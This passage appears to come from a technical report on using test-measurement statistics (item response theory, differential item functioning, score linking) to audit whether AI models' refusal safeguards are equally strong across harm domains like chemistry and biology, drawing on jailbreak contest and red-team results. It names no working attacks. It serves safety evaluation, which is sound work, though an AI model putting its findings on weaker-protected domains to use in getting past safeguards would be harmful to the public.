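P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀θ₀ + *a*ₖθₖ + *d*)))

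Here θ₀ is the model's general strictness, θₖ is its extra strength or weakness in that domain, and *d* is higher for requests that are easier to handle safely. The discriminations, *a*₀ and *a*ₖ, set the weight of each score. The bifactor model treats general and domain scores as uncorrelated, so θₖ measures only what general strictness doesn't explain.

Take a chemistry request with *a*₀ = 1.5, *a*ₖ = 1 and *d* = 0:

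| Model | General score (θ₀) | Chemistry score (θₖ) | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| Strict, but weak in chemistry | 1 | −1 | 62% |
| More lenient everywhere | 0.33 | 0 | 62% |

The last two models refuse the chemistry request equally often, and testing them on more requests like it would not tell them apart. Testing them in other domains would, because only the lenient model refuses less there too. The lenient model needs stricter safeguards in general, if it needs any change at all, while the other needs better chemistry safeguards.

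*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six statistical structures using more than 4,000 models from a leaderboard of general ability. The bifactor model predicted held-out answers best, but its average error was only slightly lower than that of a single factor (0.21 versus 0.23). A version that let the specific factors correlate with each other fitted the correlations in the data slightly better, but its error on held-out answers was 0.32. Adding more domain structure can therefore make predictions worse.

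Hardy and colleagues studied ability benchmarks, not refusals. The HarmBench audit used correlated domain factors without a separate general factor. A bifactor analysis of refusals in biology, chemistry and cyber would combine the two approaches and estimate how much of each model's domain score comes from general strictness.

### Shorter tests can skip a domain

Item response theory can also make tests shorter. In adaptive testing, software updates its estimate of θ after each answer and picks the request that should add the most information. Under the two-parameter model, that information is *a*²P(1 − P), so the best requests have high discrimination (*a*) and give the AI model being tested close to a 50% chance of responding safely.

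*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 314 risk categories, six well-chosen requests ranked models almost the same way as the full set of 5,694, with a correlation of 0.91. The reduction in requests varied widely between benchmarks. On HarmBench, choosing requests at random worked about as well as choosing them adaptively.

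Six requests cannot cover 314 categories. The method picks requests that reveal a model's overall standing, and those might all come from one or two domains. A model with a serious weakness in chemistry could then get the right overall rank without receiving a single chemistry request. To measure evenness, an auditor has to set a minimum number of requests per domain or run a separate adaptive test in each.

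Spagliardi and colleagues also found strong ceiling effects. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Estimates from item response theory still separated those 67 models, ranging from θ = 1.19 to 6.06. But differences at the top depend on only a few answers, since a score of 99.9% means one failed prompt and 99.7% means three.

Refusal rates near 100% can hide uneven safeguards, and so can very strong attacks. If a model refuses 99% of plain requests in both biology and cyber, only harder requests or attacks could reveal a difference between the safeguards in the two domains.

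Spagliardi and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each safety benchmark because they think the benchmarks target different kinds of harm and do not share one underlying quality. They also caution that safety may not be a single trait, because results often differ between categories such as violence, self-harm and deception. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a larger pool of models, but their strictness factor shows that some benchmarks overlap heavily.

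### Few models, many of them related

Safety researchers have far more requests than models, whereas exam designers usually have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed individual requests across benchmarks using 134 models and 5,055 requests. With so few models, a request can seem to separate strict models from lenient ones by chance.

The team measured this problem by splitting the models into two halves and estimating each request's discrimination separately in each half. The 25 HarmBench requests that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%.

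*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem with simulated data under 18,000 conditions. Methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which builds on this work, 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of individual items well. Researchers can check their own analysis by simulating answers from the fitted statistical model and seeing whether the method recovers the values used in the simulation.

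Simulation can also show how much two domains must differ before an analysis detects the difference. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, ran such simulations for 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Their most sensitive check detected separate abilities 79% of the time when the simulated abilities in different domains correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time when they correlated at 0.9. Refusals may behave differently from exam answers, but a study of about 30 models that finds no separate harm domains could easily have missed modest differences between them.

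The pool of 192 models contains less information than its size suggests. Alibaba built 36 of them, and five developers built 100. Models from one company often share training data, and some are versions of the same model. Hardy and colleagues use the term pseudo-replication for counting related models as if they were independent.

The 192 models come from 36 developers, an average of about five each. If they were spread evenly and the scores of models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the 192 models would give an estimate of the average score about as precise as one from 61 unrelated models. Related models can also distort the factors. If Alibaba's models shared an unusual weakness in one domain, it might show up in the analysis as a general pattern.

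The pool also lacks Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two newest models that FAR.AI could not break in any domain. It includes many open-weight models, which people often run without separate classifiers. If only a few models in a pool have a biology filter, factor analysis is unlikely to find a separate biology factor, even if such filters are the main reason safeguards are uneven in the newest commercial systems.

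## Item-bias methods applied to refusals

Factor analysis finds patterns across a whole pool of models, so it can easily miss a weakness found only in one developer's models. Exam companies have methods for comparing two groups directly to check whether a question is unfair to some test-takers. A group can do badly on a question because the question is biased or because the group knows less about the subject. An auditor faces the same problem when one developer's models refuse a chemistry request less often than another's. Their safeguards may be weak in chemistry specifically, or the models may be more lenient about everything.

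### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black job applicants sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest test maker in the US, over an Illinois exam for insurance agents that they argued discriminated against Black applicants. The two sides settled in November 1984. As Toch reported in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (1984), ETS agreed to give priority to questions that at least 40% of Black test-takers and at least 40% of white test-takers answered correctly, provided the two rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS could use other questions only if it ran short of these.

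Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, defended the settlement. Shapiro had advised Golden Rule, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the firm that represented it. They argued that psychologists had no effective way to detect biased questions, so the practical solution was to choose the questions with the smallest racial gap in each subject. ETS's general counsel called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude that a test is biased because groups get different results.

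ETS was right about the measurement. Suppose the average knowledge of two groups differs by one unit on the scale used in item response theory, and two unbiased questions have a difficulty midway between the groups' averages. If the first question has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5, the groups' success rates differ by 46 percentage points on the first and 12 on the second. The 15-point rule would favour the second question, even though it is worse at measuring knowledge.

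*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the rule to Scholastic Aptitude Test questions and found it ineffective at detecting biased ones. The paper also warned that the rule could make tests less reliable and less valid. Shapiro and colleagues reported evidence that the settlement worked, but choosing questions with small gaps will narrow the gap in total scores whether or not the rejected questions were biased.

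An auditor could make the same mistake with safeguards by dropping every chemistry request on which developers' models differ. The models would then look more alike, but the audit would lose the requests that best distinguish strict models from lenient ones.

### Comparing models of equal strictness

A test item has differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of equal overall standing have different chances of passing it. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is any difference between two groups' results. To study DIF, Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a method from medical statistics that compares people only with others who have a similar overall score. ETS was using this method to screen questions by 1992, when Dorans and Holland described it.

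The method carries over to refusals as follows:

| In an exam | In a test of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | AI model |
| Question | Harmful request |
| Correct answer | Refusal |
| Two groups of people | Two developers' models |
| Total score | Refusal strictness |

Impact can be large even when there is no DIF. Suppose models of low, middle and high strictness refuse a request 40%, 70% and 92% of the time, whichever developer built them. Developer A has 10 models of low strictness, 40 of middle and 100 of high, while Developer B has 100, 40 and 10. A's models refuse the request 83% of the time and B's 51%. The request would fail the Golden Rule test even though equally strict models refuse it at the same rate.

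In an audit of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6% of requests on average, compared with 50.7% for models with open weights. But when they matched models on overall strictness, no request showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups.

### A worked chemistry request

Suppose an auditor tests 150 models from each of two developers and sorts them into three levels of strictness, with 50 from each developer at every level. Statisticians call the group under examination the focal group and the one they compare it with the reference group. The models respond to one chemistry request as follows:

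| Strictness | Reference: refused / answered | Focal: refused / answered | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 35 / 15 | 22 / 28 | 2.97 |
| High | 46 / 4 | 38 / 12 | 3.63 |

At the low level, the odds of refusal are 20/30 for the reference group and 10/40 for the focal group. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.67. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the three levels into a common odds ratio:

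α = Σ(*A* · *D* / *N*) / Σ(*B* · *C* / *N*)

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of reference models that refused and answered, *C* and *D* are the same numbers for the focal group, and *N* is the total number of models at that level. In the example,

α = (8.00 + 9.80 + 5.52) / (3.00 + 3.30 + 1.52) = 23.32 / 7.82 ≈ 2.98.

At equal strictness, the reference models' odds of refusing are about three times those of the focal models. ETS converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

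Δ = −2.35 · ln(α) = −2.35 · ln(2.98) ≈ −2.57.

A negative delta means the focal group is less likely to refuse. ETS classes the absolute value of delta as negligible (A) below 1, moderate (B) from 1 to 1.5, and large (C) at 1.5 or above, so this request falls well inside C. If a reference model has a 50% chance of refusing, an equally strict focal model has about a 40% chance at a delta of −1, 35% at −1.5 and 25% at −2.57.

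If the developer made no difference, the expected number of refusals from the reference models would be about 85.5, but there were 101. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the Mantel–Haenszel test gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a gap at least this large.

A raw comparison of refusal rates can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose each group's refusal rate at each level stays the same, but the reference developer has 100 lenient models, 40 in the middle and 10 strict ones, while the focal developer has 10, 40 and 100. The reference models would then refuse 51% of the time and the focal models 64%. The focal developer looks safer on this request, and the request passes the Golden Rule test, even though the focal models are still less likely to refuse than reference models of equal strictness.

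### When the gap depends on strictness

The chemistry request shows uniform DIF, meaning the same group is more likely to refuse at every level of strictness. In non-uniform DIF, the size or direction of the gap changes with strictness.

Suppose the reference models refuse another request 10, 25 and 40 times out of 50 at the three levels, and the focal models refuse it 18, 25 and 32 times. The lenient focal models refuse more often than the lenient reference models, while the strict focal models refuse less often than the strict reference models. These differences cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and the Mantel–Haenszel method doesn't detect them.

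Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. The equation is

log odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂*G* + β₃θ*G*,

where θ is strictness and *G* is 0 for a reference model and 1 for a focal model. The coefficient β₂ gives the gap between the groups at θ = 0, and β₃ shows how much the gap changes with strictness. For the worked chemistry request, β₂ is about −1.1. Multiplying it by 2.35 gives almost the same delta as before.

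To decide whether a term is needed, the auditor uses a likelihood-ratio test, fitting the equation with and without the term and doubling the difference between the two log-likelihoods. For the request with crossing rates, removing β₃ gives 6.4, and a value at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the gap did not depend on strictness. Removing β₂ and β₃ together tests for either kind of DIF. Auditors can apply the same test within item response theory by checking whether the fit improves when a request has a separate difficulty and discrimination for each group.

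The size of the effect also matters, because with enough models even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, review two sets of cut-offs for judging effect size by the extra variation that the group terms explain. A value of 0.10 is negligible under one set and large under the other. An auditor should therefore choose the measure and cut-offs before seeing the results.

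### Testing a whole domain at once

A missing chemistry classifier would probably affect many requests slightly rather than one request a lot. SIBTEST, short for Simultaneous Item Bias Test, can test a whole bundle of requests together:

β = Σ π*ₖ* · (*Rₖ* − *Fₖ*)

*Rₖ* is the average number of requests in the bundle that reference models at strictness level *k* refuse, and *Fₖ* is the same average for focal models. The weight π*ₖ* is the share of all models at that level. The auditor measures strictness using only requests outside the bundle. To test chemistry, for example, they would match models on how often they refuse biology, cyber and other non-chemistry requests.

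Suppose focal models refuse an average of 1.5 fewer of 20 chemistry requests than equally strict reference models, an average gap of 7.5 percentage points per request. With 150 models in each group, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors on a single request, so testing requests one by one would probably miss it. If the total number of chemistry refusals has a standard deviation of 3 among equally strict models, the gap in total refusals across the 20-request bundle is more than 4 standard errors.

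The bundle result gives only the net difference, so a domain with no overall gap can still contain requests that need attention. For example, if the focal models are weaker than the reference models on ten of the requests and stronger by the same amount on the other ten, β is zero.

SIBTEST also corrects for errors in the matching score. Suppose two models from different developers each refuse 15 of 20 matching requests, but the first developer's models average 18 refusals and the second's average 10. Because each score is partly luck, the first model's true strictness is probably somewhat above its score and the second's somewhat below. Treating the two models as equally strict would make the first developer look stronger in chemistry than it is. SIBTEST reduces this error by using regression to adjust each group's average.

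### The method finds only relative weaknesses

Like item response theory, DIF analysis cannot detect a weakness that all models share, because both methods attribute it to the difficulty of the requests. If every model's odds of refusing the worked chemistry request fell to a tenth of their previous value, the refusal rate at the middle level would fall from 70% to 19% for the reference models and from 44% to 7% for the focal models. The odds ratio between the two groups would still be 2.97.

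If the two groups had been equally likely to refuse beforehand, they would still be, and the auditor would find no DIF. A domain with no effective safeguards could therefore pass a DIF analysis with no items flagged.

The same limit applies when an auditor compares several developers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) requires the effects for different model families to sum to zero on every item. Suppose three developers' models have chemistry weaknesses of −1, −1 and −4 on the log-odds scale. The analysis would subtract their average of −2 and report +1, +1 and −2. The first two developers would look strong in chemistry even though their safeguards are weak there.

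This limit would also affect comparisons of real models. FAR.AI found that both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much harder to break in biology than in the other four domains. If an auditor used versions of Grok and Gemini as the two groups, most of their shared extra protection in biology would look like biology requests being easy to refuse. The extra protection would be easier to see in a comparison with models from a developer that protects every domain equally.

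Chemistry DIF therefore means that one developer's models are weaker in chemistry than another's, after matching on strictness. To find out whether the safeguards are good enough, the auditor also needs an absolute measure, such as the hours of expert work needed to break them or a minimum standard like FAR.AI's.

### When the matching score is uneven

An overall strictness score includes refusals from every domain, so a strong safeguard in one can distort the results for the others. Suppose a test has 40 requests in each of four domains. The focal model has a biology filter and refuses all 40 biology requests, but only 20 in each other domain. The table compares it with evenly protected reference models, matched in two ways:

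| Domain | Focal model | Reference, matched on all requests | Reference, matched outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Chemistry | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Explosives | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Cyber | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Matching on all 160 requests pairs the focal model with a reference model that also refuses 100 of them. The focal model then looks weak in chemistry, explosives and cyber, although only its biology filter is unusual. Matching on the 120 requests outside biology pairs it with a reference model that also refuses 60 of those, and the two then differ only in biology.

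Auditors rarely know in advance which requests to leave out of the matching score, so they use a procedure called purification. They first match models on all requests and test each request for DIF. They then remove the flagged requests from the score, match the models again and retest every request, including those they removed. They repeat this until the set of flagged requests stops changing. Zheng and Yang instead used three fixed rounds, each time keeping the half of the items with the smallest differences between model families. They selected items separately within each topic and difficulty band so that the matching set would not drift towards easy questions or a single subject.

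Purification assumes that most requests are free of DIF. If the focal model's filter covered biology, explosives and cyber, but not chemistry, purification would probably keep those three domains as the baseline and flag chemistry as weak. The data would fit equally well if the model were unusually strong in the three domains or unusually weak in chemistry. The statistics alone aren't enough to determine which description is right, but knowing where the developer has added filters could help.

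### Too few models and too many tests

With 300 invented models, the 95% interval for the chemistry request's odds ratio runs from about 1.7 to 5.1. Real groups are far smaller. Stewart and colleagues, for example, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. With groups that small and similar refusal rates, the interval around the same estimate would run from about 0.5 to 17, so the auditor could not be sure which group was more likely to refuse.

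Many of the models are also closely related, as in the pool of 192. The 11 Anthropic models include two pairs that differ only in whether extended reasoning is on, and the OpenAI models include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A quirk shared by related versions can look like a consistent difference between developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their DIF results. Zheng and Yang had thousands of open-weight models, so they could limit the number from any one uploader and check whether DIF found in one half of the uploaders also appeared in the other. An auditor of commercial models can't do this, because each group has only one developer.

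Testing hundreds of requests separately also produces false alarms. HarmBench has 398 usable requests, so a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 20 even if there were no DIF. Stewart and colleagues flagged 94 when they set a separate cut-off for each request. They then simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recorded the largest difference between the groups in each set. Only 13 requests exceeded the 95th percentile of those largest differences.

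A stricter cut-off also misses more real differences. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of exam questions, warns of this trade-off and adds that many of the flags could be false when only about 5% of questions are flagged. Testing each domain as a bundle reduces the problem because five domains require only five tests.

Stewart and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a separate strictness score for each harm domain:

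| Matching score | Requests | Flags, Mantel–Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of HarmBench | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Chemical and biological harm only | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybercrime only | 67 | 2 | 4 |
| Each of the other five domains separately | 275 | 0 | 1 |

The drop suggests that many of the original flags came from combining different kinds of request in one score. Matching on whether requests were direct, contextual or about copyright had a similar effect, leaving one Mantel–Haenszel flag and two logistic regression flags. So the drop is not specific to harm domains.

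The zero for chemical and biological harm doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic protect that domain equally well. If Anthropic's models refused each of the 56 requests more often than OpenAI's models of the same overall strictness, they would have higher chemistry and biology scores. Matching on those scores would pair them with OpenAI models that are equally strict in that domain, and the difference would disappear. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching within a domain can absorb real differences. To test for such a difference, an auditor could match the models on the HarmBench requests outside the domain and test the 56 requests as a bundle. The data and code are public, though the small number of models would limit the result.

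### Reviewing a flagged request

To find out why two developers' models respond differently to a flagged request, someone has to examine the request and the answers. Reviewers who know which requests were flagged can easily invent a reason, so it is better to mix flagged requests with unflagged ones of similar difficulty and not tell reviewers which are which. Zheng and Yang did this with 250 pairs of exam questions, using two language models as reviewers. None of the ten yes-or-no features and three graded ones they checked reliably distinguished the questions with high DIF.

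A gap can have causes unrelated to safety, such as a judge misclassifying refusals written in one developer's style. One of the two judges in Stewart and colleagues' data was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a preference for familiar wording could affect the comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. To test this, people could label a sample of answers from both developers without knowing which developer's model wrote each one. If the gap disappears with their labels, the judge probably caused it.

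The wording of a request may also explain the gap. One developer's models might treat an ambiguous chemistry question as schoolwork while another's treat it as a threat. The auditor can write several clearer versions that ask for the same dangerous help. If the gap remains in all of them, a real difference in safeguards becomes more likely. The developers' policies may also differ on whether to answer the request, in which case the flag does not show that a safeguard failed.

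Exam makers normally remove a question if the cause of its DIF is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Cichrová and colleagues point out that keeping the question may be reasonable if the cause is part of the subject. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which analysed 42,180 school exam questions, found that many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the test makers had included on purpose. Similarly, a test of evenness should detect a chemistry gap caused by a missing filter, and an auditor who removed the requests that reveal it to make the test "fair" would hide the gap.

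### DIF studies of language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply DIF methods to language models, but none compares one harm domain with another. Most concern ability. Zheng and Yang examined five general benchmarks and found that DIF mattered mainly for close rankings. When they rescored models using only the half of the items with the least DIF, the overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places in four of the five benchmarks, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with a random half of the items.

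*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their translations. On average, 48.3% of items in the maths benchmark MGSM and 31.8% in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU showed significant differential item functioning (DIF).

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied the same idea to safety. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models on 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. Their statistical model separates a model's general safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the overall effect of the language, and any remaining gap for a particular prompt in a particular language, which is the DIF. To fix the scale, they picked 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and assumed that their DIF was close to zero.

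Prompts with large gaps clustered in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations had caused some of the most extreme gaps, so those gaps reflected flaws in the test rather than in the safeguards. Overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, though.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one underlying quality accounted for most of the differences between models. Stewart and colleagues did not find this in their audit of HarmBench. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a single strictness score is a reasonable basis for matching models. But their evidence was much weaker on a second set of prompts, where the leading factor was 3.3 times as large as the next, just above their minimum of 3, compared with 7.4 times on the first set. The two studies may disagree because they tested different things, since HarmBench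 also includes copyright requests.

Comparing languages is easier than comparing harm domains because the same prompt can be translated into every language. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, the subject and intended danger can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions. An auditor can also compare two developers' models on the same chemistry requests. But a chemistry request has no equivalent version in biology, so a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can't determine whether a set of chemistry requests is as hard to refuse as a set of biology requests.

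## Comparing a chemistry score with a biology score

Exam boards face an easier version of this problem when they write a new edition of an exam. They solve it by linking, which means putting scores from different tests on a common scale. Gray Swan publishes data suitable for linking, with results for 54 models on each of two benchmarks, one for chemical misuse and one for biological misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones. Linking can help determine whether the safeguards are really weaker in biology, but it can't make the two percentages interchangeable.

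### How Gray Swan gets its scores

Both benchmarks use jailbreak attacks to seek a model's help with weapons, in a single message or over a longer conversation. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan keeps the requests private to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the biology requests are as dangerous, or as obviously dangerous, as the chemistry ones.

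The attacks come from public contests that offer prize money for breaking models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them succeeded. If those people know more about one field than the other, their attacks may be better in that field.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales could be a reason to doubt a ranking of companies, but they give Gray Swan no obvious motive to favour one harm domain.

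The tracker's newest reports include three models with scores in both domains:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

If every attempt on Astra had the average chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 tries in chemistry and 34 in biology. That is a fair description of the results on this test, but Astra's biology safeguards aren't necessarily weaker than its chemistry safeguards, since the requests, the attacks or the judge could also have produced the gap.

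A score for one attempt also doesn't show how fast safeguards fail under repeated attempts, so two domains with equal scores could differ a lot against a persistent attacker. Suppose two domains both have a 3% break rate on one attempt. In one, 3 of 100 requests break every time and the others never do, so the rate is still 3% after 50 attempts on each request. In the other, every request has a 3% chance of breaking on each attempt, so 78% of them have broken after 50 attempts. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards both weaken under sustained pressure.

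### Prediction, alignment and equating

Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, who also worked on DIF, divided links between tests into prediction, scale alignment and equating.

Prediction uses regression to estimate a score on one test from a score on another, and the estimate can't be reversed. Suppose chemistry and biology scores have a correlation of 0.8. A model one standard deviation weaker than average in chemistry should then be about 0.8 standard deviations weaker than average in biology. But predicting chemistry from that biology score gives 0.64 standard deviations weaker than average, not 1. An auditor could use prediction to choose which models to test next in biology, but not to establish which chemistry score corresponds to which biology score.

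Scale alignment uses a single conversion that works in both directions, usually by matching scores that have the same standing in some reference group. Growth charts do this for children's height and weight. A child can be at the 90th percentile for both, and a doctor may worry if the two percentiles are far apart. The two scores still measure different things, so weighing a child is not a substitute for measuring their height.

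Equating goes further and makes the scores interchangeable. Two candidates who sat different editions of an exam can then compete for the same university place. Psychometricians usually give five requirements for it:

| Requirement | Meaning | Do chemistry and biology tests meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same quality | No, if different filters or training protect the two domains |
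| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | They can, with enough attempts in each |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and then converting it back returns the original | Yes, with a suitable method |
| Equity | No test-taker has a reason to prefer one test | No, for a model with a filter in only one domain |
| Population invariance | Every group of test-takers gives the same conversion | Probably not, if developers protect different domains |

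A chemistry score can be less precise than a biology score even when both come from the same number of attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts per domain, Astra would have 14 breaks in chemistry and 29 in biology. The standard error of the log-odds would then be 0.27 in chemistry and 0.19 in biology. A tester would need about twice as many chemistry attempts to match the precision of the biology score.

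The equity requirement comes from Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, who showed that two tests meet it exactly only if they have no measurement error or are so alike that they don't need equating. Exam boards therefore treat equity as an ideal and approximate it by writing every edition to the same specification. A chemistry test and a biology test can't approximate it this way. A developer that has built only a biology filter would much rather have its model take the biology test.

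Better requests would not solve this, because equating treats chemistry and biology scores as interchangeable. That rules out a model being truly stronger in one domain than in the other, which is the difference an auditor wants to find. Alignment allows for this difference and can show that a model has a worse standing in biology than in chemistry, compared with a stated group of models.

### Collecting data for a link

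In a single-group design, the same test-takers take both tests. Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, who wrote a standard textbook on equating, warn that people get tired or learn from the first test, so examiners often give half the group the tests in reverse order. Models don't get tired or learn between separate conversations, but their developers may change the filters between tests, as SecureBio found with BioTIER. Mixing chemistry and biology attempts in one testing session would avoid most of this problem.

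An equivalent-groups design splits the test-takers at random and gives each half a different test. This works well with thousands of students but badly with 54 models. Suppose the models' log-odds of breaking have a standard deviation of 1 in each domain and a correlation of 0.9 between domains. Testing 27 models on chemistry and the other 27 on biology would estimate the average gap between the domains to within about 0.53, with 95% confidence. Testing all 54 on both would estimate it to within about 0.12.

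Random assignment could be more useful when applied to the attackers. If contest participants choose their own domain, chemists may attack the chemistry safeguards and leave biology to people with less training. Assigning participants to domains at random would make the two groups about equally skilled.

The remaining design uses an anchor, which is material that both tests share. Exam boards, for example, often repeat some questions each year. Suppose this year's candidates score 6 points higher than last year's on the whole exam, but their answers to the repeated questions suggest they are only 4 points better. This year's exam must then be about 2 points easier. The calculation works only if the repeated questions are typical of both exams, and it is hard to find material that is typical of both a chemistry test and a biology test.

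### Aligning the published scores

Gray Swan's data fit the single-group design, because the same models have scores in both domains. Log-odds are a suitable scale for them because, like the odds ratios for MLCommons' hazards, they measure a difference relative to the starting rate. For chemical and biological break rates *p*_C and *p*_B, the gap is

gap = ln[*p*_B / (1 − *p*_B)] − ln[*p*_C / (1 − *p*_C)].

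Astra's gap between biology and chemistry log-odds is −3.51 − (−4.25), or 0.74. The simplest alignment assumes that biology is easier to break by the same amount for every model, and estimates that amount as the average gap, which is 0.40 across the three models. Adding 0.40 to a model's chemistry log-odds gives the biology log-odds expected if its safeguards were equally strong in both domains.

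| Model | Gap | Gap minus the mean of 0.40 | Biology rate expected | Biology rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0.09 | −0.31 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.74 | +0.34 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.37 | −0.03 | 3.4% | 3.3% |

By this measure, Astra is somewhat weaker in biology and Neon is somewhat weaker in chemistry, even though both break more often in biology. Sol is about the same in both. The result for Neon is consistent with FAR.AI's test of an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke in chemistry but not in biology.

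The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant gap. The three models' log-odds vary more in chemistry (standard deviation 0.74) than in biology (0.43). Linear linking, a common alternative, matches the standard deviations as well as the averages. It gives expected biology rates of 6.1% for Neon, 2.7% for Astra and 3.6% for Sol, all within about 0.3 percentage points of the observed rates, so the leans almost disappear.

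The right version depends on why the models differ less in biology. If Gray Swan's biology requests are worse at separating strong safeguards from weak ones, linear linking is a sensible correction. If OpenAI has done more to protect chemistry than biology, while Google has protected both about equally, linear linking hides a real difference. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is correct, and linear linking, with two adjustable numbers, will fit three points closely whatever the cause.

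Using all 54 models would give a much better estimate of the usual relationship and make it easier to spot a model that fell far from the line. It would still be unclear whether the requests or the safeguards had caused the line's slope.

The choice of models also affects the average gap, which serves as the zero point. If the average across the full panel were 0.80, all three models in the table would lean weak in chemistry, including Astra, which currently does not, even though its own scores would be the same. Two of the three models are from OpenAI and one is from Google, so OpenAI counts twice as much in the average. Giving each company equal weight lowers the mean gap to 0.32 and moves Sol from −0.03 to +0.05.

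The conversion also differs between the two companies' models, as it would if population invariance failed. For a model that breaks in 2% of chemistry attempts, the expected biology rate is 3.4% using the average gap for OpenAI's models and 2.2% using the average gap for Neon's.

Chance could explain some of this too. Distinguishing Astra's gap from Neon's at the usual 5% level would take about 1,300 independent attempts per domain on each model. Attempts that reuse the same requests and attacks carry less information, so the real number would be higher.

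The part of the gap that all three models share is just as hard to interpret. All three break more often in biology. In the alignment, this counts as an effect of the test, but it could also be a weakness that OpenAI and Google share. FAR.AI's results make a shared weakness less likely, because biology was the hardest domain to break in its tests, but those tests used older models.

### What could tie the two domains together

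#### The same attacks

An auditor could use the same attacks in both domains, as FAR.AI did when it tested four models under identical conditions. This prevents the auditor from using a stronger set of attacks in one domain, but an attack may still suit one domain better than the other.

Suppose attack X succeeds on 10% of chemistry requests and 2% of biology requests, and attack Y succeeds on 2% of chemistry requests and 10% of biology requests. A test with 80 variants of X and 20 of Y gives success rates of 8.4% in chemistry and 3.6% in biology. With 20 variants of X and 80 of Y, the two rates swap. Both tests use the same model, and each uses the same attacks in both domains. In FAR.AI's random search, the attacks that worked tended to work in only one domain.

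An attack's difficulty can vary between models. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attack methods on the same 100 requests. At its best setting, one method succeeded on 75% of requests with Qwen3-0.6B and 69% with Mistral 7B. The other succeeded on 52% with Qwen and 81% with Mistral. A tester who used only one method would be wrong to assume that the other ranks the two models in the same order.

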